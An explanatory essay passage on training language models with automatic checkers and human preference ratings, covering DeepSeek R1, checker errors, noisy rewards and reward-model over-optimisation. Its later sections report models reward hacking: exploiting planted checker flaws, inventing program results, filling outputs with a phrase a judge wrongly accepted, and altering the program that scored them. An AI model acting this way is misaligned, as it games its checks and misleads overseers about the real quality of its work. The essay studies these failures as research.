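After training on the curated examples alone, the model was much better than R1-Zero at general requests but 19 points worse on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. The finished R1 made up the loss on AIME and was far better at programming, but it stayed nine points behind R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and four behind in science. DeepSeek changed so much between the two models that we can't tell how much of this gap came from making R1 more readable.

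The large gains on general requests came in the last stage, when DeepSeek introduced preference training. The replies probably improved less for people than these gains suggest. DeepSeek's reward model had learned from 66,000 comparisons that another language model made using ArenaHard's prompt format, so R1 was trained to satisfy a judge much like the one ArenaHard uses. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek calls scaling up pure reinforcement learning "an open challenge".

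### Checkable tasks in late 2026

School competitions are now a poor test of the best models. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem in the mathematics of waves that Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply. The conjecture is that they can do so only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019.

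OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension. A Chinese news report, Yang's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), dates the proof to 18 October and says the key was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in every dimension. A day later OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The same announcement included a Lean-checked refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption that hundreds of computer science papers had relied on.

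The proof checker Lean extends automatic checking beyond questions with an answer key, because it can check a proof that nobody has seen before. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) catalogues manuscripts that an internal OpenAI model produced, and uses a badge to mark the results that have a Lean version. OpenAI warns that some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues".

Progress in software has been similarly fast. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviews several tests. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report and runs the project's own tests on its repair. Scores rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a small training program without failing its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average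 in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

A correct proof can still communicate its idea poorly. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what the results mean. Lean can check that each step follows, but not whether a mathematician will understand the idea from reading the proof.

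### Do the gains carry over to unchecked tasks?

If practice on mathematics and code also made models better at explaining and consoling, the lack of a checker for those tasks would matter much less. Karpathy calls this hoped-for transfer the "neural net magic of generalization", and he does not treat it as certain.

In DeepSeek's second stage, the model practised almost entirely on checkable tasks, so the results give a rough measure of what such training improves. Its score rose by 15 points on AIME and by 16 on the Chinese mathematics olympiad. On general requests, its AlpacaEval score rose by about six points and its ArenaHard score fell by about four. DeepSeek concludes that this kind of training had "limited influence" on tests of user preference. The judge in those tests was a language model with biases, so the tests could have missed a modest improvement in the replies, though they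 would have been less likely to miss a gain as large as the one in mathematics.

Oh and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained copies of one model in different ways, then measured each copy's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH500, and how consistently it stayed in character in role-play. Of the three measures, the role-play score is the closest to writing a letter in the right voice.

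| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 42.5% | 3.19 |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 75.8% | 34.6% | 2.53 |
| RLVR | 86.1% | 46.8% | 3.06 |
| RLVR with a random persona in each prompt | 86.4% | 47.1% | 3.41 |

Ordinary RLVR improved the model's mathematics and slightly worsened its role-play. In the experiment in the last row, the reward still depended only on the mathematical answer, but the prompts included instructions to solve each problem as some character, and the model's role-play ended up better than before training. So practice with a checker can help an unchecked skill, at least if the practice exercises that skill too. The differences in role-play are small, and this was one experiment with one kind of character test.

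Anthropic is more optimistic, writing that every capability it can measure, "including those that feel 'squishier'", has so far followed the same curve. Its examples are code quality and success on open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code used to be worse than human code and is now about as good.

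Anthropic also looked for signs of better judgement in research. It found 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent.

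This is decent evidence that models are improving at tasks without an answer key, but weaker evidence about communication. A debugging session has an outcome, since the program either stops crashing or doesn't, and the judge of the research suggestions had the benefit of hindsight. A judge of condolence letters has nothing comparable. In both measurements, Claude was also judging Claude. And improvement on both kinds of task doesn't show that practice on checkable tasks improved the others, because developers also train on tasks without checkers, as DeepSeek did in its final stage.

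Some slow improvement may escape notice because people ask only whether a model succeeds. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher asked 12 models from a three-year period to reproduce a piece of research, a task that is hard to verify. Measuring partial progress revealed a steady trend behind what had looked like a sudden new ability. The earliest models' attempts were so far off that a checker would have had nothing to grade. A single task can't establish a general rule, but this one suggests that a task may look uncheckable partly because models are still bad at it.

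Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that all of the visible improvement is real. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), he argued that models produce the answers their users will find convincing. They have become better at avoiding mistakes that people can detect, so their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to refute instead of more accurate. If he is right, judges' scores could keep rising after real quality had levelled off, and unverifiable skills would plateau lower than the curves suggest. Ord was giving his impression from using the models and offered no measurement, but judges' scores can't easily refute him because the judges would make the same mistake as the users.

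Ord also thinks that mathematics is only partly checkable, because there are infinitely many true statements and somebody has to decide which are interesting. He doubts that current systems can do this, or invent a new theory as Claude Shannon did when he founded information theory. The October proofs came after the interview and were much stronger than the results he was discussing, but they do not refute his point, because the question about waves came from Sogge.

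### Checkable tasks that are hard to repeat

Even an accurate check may not be enough to make a task easy to learn. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, asks in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* why models have been slower to learn to use ordinary computer programs than to write code. It is easy to check whether an online order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand copies of a model rehearsing the same purchase. A developer can give all those copies the same software project to practise on. Patel calls this property "grindability", and it combines two of Karpathy's conditions for practice, resettable and efficient. Patel admits there are other explanations, such as a shortage of good visual training data.

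DeepSeek had run into a similar problem. Testing large software projects took so long that the company did little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 was not much better at such work than DeepSeek's earlier model. Later scores on SWE-bench show that this obstacle was temporary. Patel expects it to go away for computer use too, once models can build accurate copies of common websites to practise on.

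He sees no such solution for building a business or winning an election. The outcome eventually becomes clear, but that may take years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which speech made the difference. Much communication, including letters of condolence, has the same problem.

Patel considers it an open question whether practice in artificial environments will transfer to such tasks. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he pointed out that AI companies were buying separate environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that they would not need to do this if they were close to a system that learned as people do. The argument has some force, but a company might also pay for direct practice because it is quicker than waiting for skills to transfer.

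Patel proposes that models learn from the work they do for users. After a week on a project, the user would give the model a thumbs up or down, and if it was a thumbs up, the developer would train the model on the lessons of that week. Models could then learn tasks that no simulator can reproduce. But instead of an answer key, the training would rely on the opinion of one user, who may have left much of the work unchecked.

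## When the automatic checker is wrong

People write both the answer key and the program that compares answers with it, so either can contain mistakes, even though a key seems a much safer guide than a user who may not have checked the work. A checker makes a false negative when it rejects a good answer, and a false positive when it accepts a bad one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors in RLVR and concludes that the damage depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can learn to trigger the mistake.

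### How often checkers are wrong

Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. A crude checker that expects "1/2" will reject "0.5". According to Gupta and Joshi, when rule-based checkers accept an answer in mathematics, it is right at least 99 per cent of the time, but the checkers accept only 86 to 93 per cent of right answers. On general science questions, they accept 35 to 58 per cent of them. The share accepted depends heavily on the settings. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted from 54 to 95 per cent of answers mathematically identical to the key.

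Unit tests run a program on sample inputs, so their errors are mostly false positives, in which a program passes the tests but fails on other inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' success rates fell by up to 19 to 29 per cent. In 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from a version of SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. A model trying to fix the bug would presumably produce such repairs less often. Adding tests can also introduce errors, because the tests that a language model wrote to catch these wrong repairs were defective 62 per cent of the time and rejected the correct repair.

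The checker's answer key may be wrong. About 11 per cent of HumanEval's reference solutions contain errors. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a collection that pairs questions in plain English with database queries meant to answer them. They had to correct 372.

Whether a checker has made an error can also depend on what the developer wants. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined 2,000 answers from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and, using Claude as the judge, found flawed reasoning behind 26 per cent of the correct ones. The checker was right to accept these if only the final number matters, but they are false positives if a student is supposed to learn from the solution.

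A proof checker such as Lean closes this gap by inspecting every step. But it verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and somebody must first translate the mathematical question into that statement. If the translator accidentally writes a theorem about numbers that are both even and odd, the theorem is true and trivial to prove but useless, because no such numbers exist. An audit of five collections of Lean problems reported 4,833 defects, including empty statements of this kind and statements that nobody could prove. Formal statements of famous conjectures probably contain fewer such errors, because they are short compared with the proofs and many mathematicians will read them.

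### What random errors do to training

Suppose that a checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b, and that its errors are otherwise random. Let t be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns a on average and a right one earns 1 − b, so

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) · t

The constant a doesn't affect GRPO, because it raises an attempt's expected reward and the group's average by the same amount. That leaves the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − a − b.

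With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a right answer earns 0.8 on average, a wrong one earns 0.1, and J is 0.7. In a group of eight attempts with two right answers, the average is (2 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.275. The right answers are then 0.525 above average and the wrong ones 0.175 below. A perfect checker would have given 0.75 and 0.25, so both signals have shrunk to 70 per cent of their size but still point the right way. (GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors also change.)

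If a and b are both 0.5, J is zero. Right and wrong answers get the same reward on average, so the model can't learn anything from it. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, J is −0.1. Wrong answers then get slightly more reward on average than right ones, and training should make the model worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested these predictions by training a small Qwen model from Alibaba on about 10,000 programming problems. They ran the real tests on each attempt, then flipped some of the results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. The table shows the averages after training.

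| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model learned when J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero and forgot nearly everything when J was just below zero. False positives also did more damage than false negatives at the same J. A formula from Rad and colleagues may explain why. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ, the average reward gap between right and wrong attempts is J/σ. For a question that the model gets right one time in eight, the gap is 1.58 with 70 per cent false negatives but only 0.68 with 70 per cent false positives, because false positives make rewards vary more within the group.

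In theory, random errors with a positive J only slow the model down. With J at 0.5, it would need about twice as many steps to make the same progress. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, so it can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. But if training also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference policy, the model settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker signal leaves it permanently closer to where it started.

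Some models can learn even when many of their rewards are wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for every attempt at a random 40 per cent of questions. A Qwen model trained this way still improved from about 5 per cent to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9 per cent. When the rewards were reversed for half of the questions, it failed to learn.

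Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why reversing whole groups does so little harm. Turning every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1 exactly reverses each advantage A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

With p = 0.4, a fifth of the signal remains, and over thousands of questions that can be enough. In the paper's programming experiments, reversing up to 20 per cent of groups reduced performance by less than one percentage point on average, although the uncertainty range at 20 per cent includes a loss of nearly three points.

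Lv and colleagues expected errors to matter even less when they affect single attempts instead of whole groups, but Plesner and colleagues found that they did more harm. With verdicts reversed on 10 per cent of attempts, their Qwen model peaked at 0.864, against 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors. They ran the single-attempt version only twice, so the difference may be partly luck. But GRPO rescales each group after the errors have occurred, so two kinds of error with the same J need not have the same effect.

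J also doesn't predict which models will cope. When Lv and colleagues reversed 30 per cent of the questions, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, even though J was still 0.4. They attributed this to Llama's weaker reasoning.

### Wrong answers that stay wrong

In these experiments, a question that got the wrong rewards once would often get the right ones the next time, but a mistake in an answer key affects the rewards every time the question is used. The model may also tend to make the same mistake, especially if another model wrote the key.

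Zhu and Kang rechecked a collection of answers that the Qwen model had produced and that had been marked wrong. Earlier researchers had trained on the same collection and reported that a model could learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. But 16.4 per cent of the answers were in fact right, and these false negatives had spoiled the earlier experiment. Some questions had several valid answers and the key listed only one. In other cases the checker had failed to recognise the right answer in an unfamiliar format.

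After training with the right answers removed, the model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on a correct key. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box, and it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts. When a question's label is wrong, the checker rejects the right answer and rewards the model's most common mistake, so training gives the model no incentive to try other answers. The loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 at 100 per cent, averaged over several tests.

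The mistakes in BIRD were made by people, and they also harmed training. Across five models, training on the original 600 examples gave results 5 to 12 per cent lower than training on the corrected ones. Zhu and Kang conclude that earlier claims of robustness are invalid. Gupta and Joshi argue, more convincingly, that the two sides studied different errors. Random reversals largely cancel out over many questions, whereas a wrong answer key keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

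### Errors that a model can exploit

Mistakes in an answer key affect only the questions it gets wrong, but a model can gain reward on every question by exploiting an error in the checker. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted exploitable errors in a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained one model from the Qwen family and one from the openly documented OLMo family, then measured real accuracy with a correct checker.

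| The checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Made no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejected half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepted half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Also accepted answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Also accepted anything with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
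| Also accepted anything with the name of a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The last two checkers differ only in the word they accept, and neither word has anything to do with arithmetic. The models adopted the style that went with each word, rather than just adding it to their usual solutions. They put the polite word at the start of an ordinary worked solution, which was often right, and gave the name of the programming language with a piece of code and an invented result.

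Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the attempts that contain the word. With eight attempts again, two right and six wrong, each right attempt has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If the word appears in one right attempt and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58) / 2, or about +0.58. If the word appears only in wrong attempts, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

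When a common word had a positive conditional advantage, training usually stalled, because nearly every attempt soon contained the word and earned full reward. That left no differences in reward for the model to learn from. When a common word had a negative conditional advantage, the model learned the habit that produced wrong answers, and accuracy collapsed. Rare words with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they did any harm.

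The damage is hard to predict from an error rate measured before training. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low caused a plateau. A checker that accepted errors on only one side made fewer mistakes at first but did more harm, especially to OLMo, probably because it pushed the model consistently in one direction.

Using the correct checker on every tenth step was enough to overcome most of the plateau. Preventing the collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model usually learned to solve the sums but kept using the rewarded word.

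Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. A model can learn to avoid whatever triggers a wrongful rejection and still be rewarded for right answers. This supports DeepSeek's decision to use answer keys and tests instead of a reward model for R1-Zero's mathematics and code, at least where the checker's main fault is being too strict.

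The planted errors were artificial, but models have found real ones too. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the language model checking the answers could mistake an empty opening phrase for a correct answer. By the end, 94 per cent of the outputs were that phrase. In other experiments, models could alter the program that scored them, and some learned to do so. But models do not learn to exploit every weakness. In one study, incomplete tests raised the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. A model can learn to exploit a gap in the tests only if it produces wrong answers that pass because of the gap often enough for training to reinforce them.

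### Why random rewards improved some models

In 2025 researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, even though J is zero for random rewards and the model should learn nothing from them. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the study, writes in the Interconnects newsletter article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that other "broken rewards" helped too. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

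The original study suggested that GRPO's clip might be the cause. If the clip limits the rewarded increase to 20 per cent, an output with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but one with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even random updates may therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen tended to reason in a code-like style, which suited these problems.

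Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced clear gains on these problems, while random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

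*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clip's effect is too small to explain the gains, and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family as well. On this account, the gains depend on how good the model already is, because a strong model makes few mistakes for a coin flip to reward.

None of these three explanations fully accounts for the results of Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Random rewards also helped OLMo with newly generated problems, which it could not have memorised. The researchers also took two saved copies of OLMo from slightly different points in its original training, and trained both on the same attempts with the same random rewards. With one set of attempts, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. Both copies were trained on the same number of mistakes rewarded by chance, so that number can't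 explain the difference.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 per cent. The researchers think the prompt brings out a skill the model already has but uses unreliably, and that random updates sometimes strengthen that skill. The best run doesn't show the typical effect, however. Across twelve later copies of OLMo, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points.

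Lv and colleagues got a similar result by rewarding phrases such as "first, I need to", regardless of the answer. Qwen reached 70.2 per cent on MATH-500, but its score then fell as it kept reconsidering its solutions until it ran out of space. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward was good. A developer needs to compare it with the score after training with random rewards, using problems newer than the model.

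Few studies meet that standard. Of the 46 in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, most used mathematics, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. The tolerance for random error may therefore partly reflect how much mathematics Qwen had already learned. Some central results also come from a single run.

A little evidence comes from tasks that are harder to check. Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen to answer general requests, using reward models that agreed with human ratings 85, 75 or 65 per cent of the time. The first two reward models produced similar results, and the third produced clearly worse ones. But the training lasted only 200 steps, which may have been too short for Qwen to find the kinds of answers that the reward models overrated.

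### Is checking easier than solving?

Jason Wei's verifier's law relies on tasks for which checking is much easier than solving. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that checking is not easier in general. His example is writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is easy to do, since the program can just print "hello" and end. But no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. Checking is harder here because the checker must be right about every program it might be given, while the programmer needs to write only one that halts.

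Critics replied that a checker does not have to settle every case. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that might be 6.000001 inches, you can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. In the same way, you can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

Wentworth answered that this works for borderline cases but not against an adversary, who will look for something that seems obviously fine but isn't. Reinforcement learning can create this problem without an adversary. The models that learned to make up a program's output didn't need to understand the checker, because training reinforced whatever the checker accepted.

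A better reply is that the checker can require evidence. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recognising that a number is the product of two primes can be very hard. It becomes easy if the solver supplies the two primes. Lean works similarly, because it only has to check that the proof supplied with a theorem is valid, not find out for itself whether the theorem is true.

Where no such proof exists, a second AI could look for flaws. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming one is usually easy once somebody has pointed to it. But a developer who fixes every reported hole still doesn't know whether there are others. Wentworth also doubts that people can always recognise a flaw when shown it, and gives the example of juries, which are unreliable even though a lawyer on each side points out the other's mistakes. One critic objected that juries may be unreliable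 for other reasons.

Wentworth is right that checking is not always easier than solving, but the replies show that a developer can often make it easier by changing what the solver has to provide. This works well for a theorem and less well for a large program. An essay can come with sources, but somebody still has to read them and judge whether they support its claims. It is hard to think of anything the writer of a condolence letter could attach to prove that the letter will comfort its reader.

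## Summaries ranked by paid raters

A summary is easier to check than a condolence letter because a reader can compare it with the original text, but programs are bad at making that comparison. For years researchers relied on ROUGE, a score that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. ROUGE can miss errors that reverse the meaning, because "the landlord sued the tenant" and "the tenant sued the landlord" contain the same words. In the 2020 paper *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used paid raters to judge summaries instead. Their procedure became the standard form of RLHF.

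### How comparisons become a reward

The researchers used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. They first trained a language model to imitate these summaries. The rest of the training had three steps.

The first step was to collect comparisons. A rater read a post and two summaries of it, then chose the better summary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. OpenAI collected about 65,000 of these choices.

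Next, the researchers fitted a reward model to the choices. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, the reward r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two rewards into a predicted choice:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If summary A has a reward of 1.4 and summary B has 0.4, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a rater will pick A. The loss is −log of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the rewards to make the average loss as small as possible. The best-fitting difference is about 1 if 73 of 100 raters pick A, and about 2.2 if 90 do.

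Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore show that A is better than B, but not whether either is good.

In the last step, reinforcement learning trained the policy to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for straying from the starting model π_ref:

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Suppose β is 0.05 and training has made some summary 1,000 times more likely than it was at the start. The penalty is 0.05 × log 1,000, or about 0.35, so training favours the change only if the summary's reward is high enough to outweigh it. On average the penalty equals β times the divergence D, as it did for Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent that stayed close to human play. Here, though, the penalty is meant to keep summaries within the range the reward model can judge. The reward model learned from summaries much like those the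 starting model writes, and its scores for anything stranger are little more than guesses.

After training on human feedback, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that raters preferred to the Reddit authors' own 61 per cent of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the Reddit summaries, was preferred 43 per cent of the time. Reddit users' summaries are not a high standard, but the models trained on feedback also summarised news articles nearly as well as people had, without any training on news.

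### What an agreement rate can hide

OpenAI's researchers judged some of the pairs themselves. The raters agreed with them 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time.

If one of the two summaries really is better, an agreement rate gives an estimate of how often raters find it. Let each of two raters be right with probability p, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

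p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p ≈ 0.84. A majority of three such raters is right when at least two are, which has a probability of p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93 per cent. On these assumptions, 73 per cent agreement is quite good, and a developer can get cleaner labels just by paying more raters and taking the majority answer.

When raters share a bias, however, adding more of them can make the majority verdict less accurate. If the worse summary sounds more convincing, so that each rater is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three raters is right 35 per cent of the time, and a vote of eleven only 25 per cent.

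The agreement rate alone can't tell a developer which situation applies. Imagine a collection in which raters are right 90 per cent of the time on seven pairs out of ten and 40 per cent of the time on the other three. Two raters would again agree 73 per cent of the time, but the labels would be much worse:

| | All pairs equally hard | Three in ten pairs misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 73% | 73% |
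| One rater is right | 84% | 75% |
| A majority of three is right | 93% | 79% |
| A majority of eleven is right | over 99% | 77% |

In the second column, accuracy falls towards 70 per cent as the number of raters grows, because the majority eventually gets every misleading pair wrong. To find out which column describes real data, somebody has to establish the right answers independently of the raters.

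### Mistakes that raters share

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did this for factual errors. They had several models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Some of the requests came with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each reply, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. This is the share of replies that each group marked as containing a factual error, leaving out replies in which the model refused:

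| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative replies, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The researchers knew what they were testing and checked only about 300 replies for each type of error, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a gap of 2 to 25 per cent is too large for these limitations to explain.

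Carelessness is not a good explanation either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included replies that answered a different request, and the crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97 per cent of the time. They also marked these replies as less factual, although they were supposed to judge facts regardless of the request, apparently because a bad first impression affected their other judgements. They were also supposed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for checking two replies for seven kinds of error, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

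Combining verdicts did not solve the problem. The study used the most common verdict on each reply, so a reply was judged free of errors if fewer than half of the crowdworkers noticed one.

A separate group gave each reply an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. More assertive replies tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores, since better replies may also sound more confident. Still, training on such scores rewards a model for sounding sure of itself. Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality, though the models differed in other ways too.

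Length has a similar effect. The crowdworkers preferred longer replies until the replies became repetitive. OpenAI's summarising models also learned to write longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that this accounted for about five percentage points of the preference for their 6.7-billion-parameter model, which still won about 65 per cent of comparisons after they corrected for length. The reward model was more biased towards length than the people it learned from. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the new version 76 per cent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time.

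Disagreement may be one source of such shortcuts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. If half the raters want detail and half want brevity, their choices partly cancel out, and a shared bias towards neat formatting has relatively more influence.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

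Training can turn a small bias in the reward model into a large one in the policy. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against the same reward model, each with a weaker penalty for departing from the starting model. At first, raters liked the summaries better as the predicted reward rose. As the reward rose further, they liked the summaries less, and eventually preferred those of the starting model. This is over-optimisation, in which a policy raises its reward at the expense of what the reward was supposed to measure. One of the policies summarised a post by a 28-year-old who wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, and its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

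*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, because mapping the effect with people would have taken an enormous number of comparisons. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and treated the gold model's scores as the true quality of the resulting replies.

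They used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies and the reward model picks one. The other was reinforcement learning. With d = √D as the distance from the starting model, the gold reward R followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the results, with α for the initial gain and β for the later loss, so β no longer means the weight of the penalty. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n reward would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and return to zero at d = 5. The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

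Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimise more. Penalising the policy for straying from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early, and gave no better result at the same distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

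Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose that the reward is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both with a normal distribution. Among replies whose reward is some amount above average, the true quality is above average by that amount times

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true quality, 80 per cent of the apparent gain is real. More noise lowers this share but never makes it negative. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must be more systematic. Gao and colleagues suggest that the policy starts producing outputs for which the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

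Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should help, because the reward model can then learn from the new outputs. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this k times adds β · d · log k to the final gold reward.

More data also helps, but very slowly. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

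√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence from the starting model. Their explanation is that optimisation resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2. The formula also implies that a developer should let the policy stray further only as fast as log M grows. Going further gives the policy room to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

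The researchers tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The curve still fitted well after they added noise that reversed 33.6 per cent of the labels, mostly for pairs of similar quality. This is encouraging about random errors, but in both studies the gold model was right by definition, so neither could measure what happens when raters mistake confidence for accuracy.

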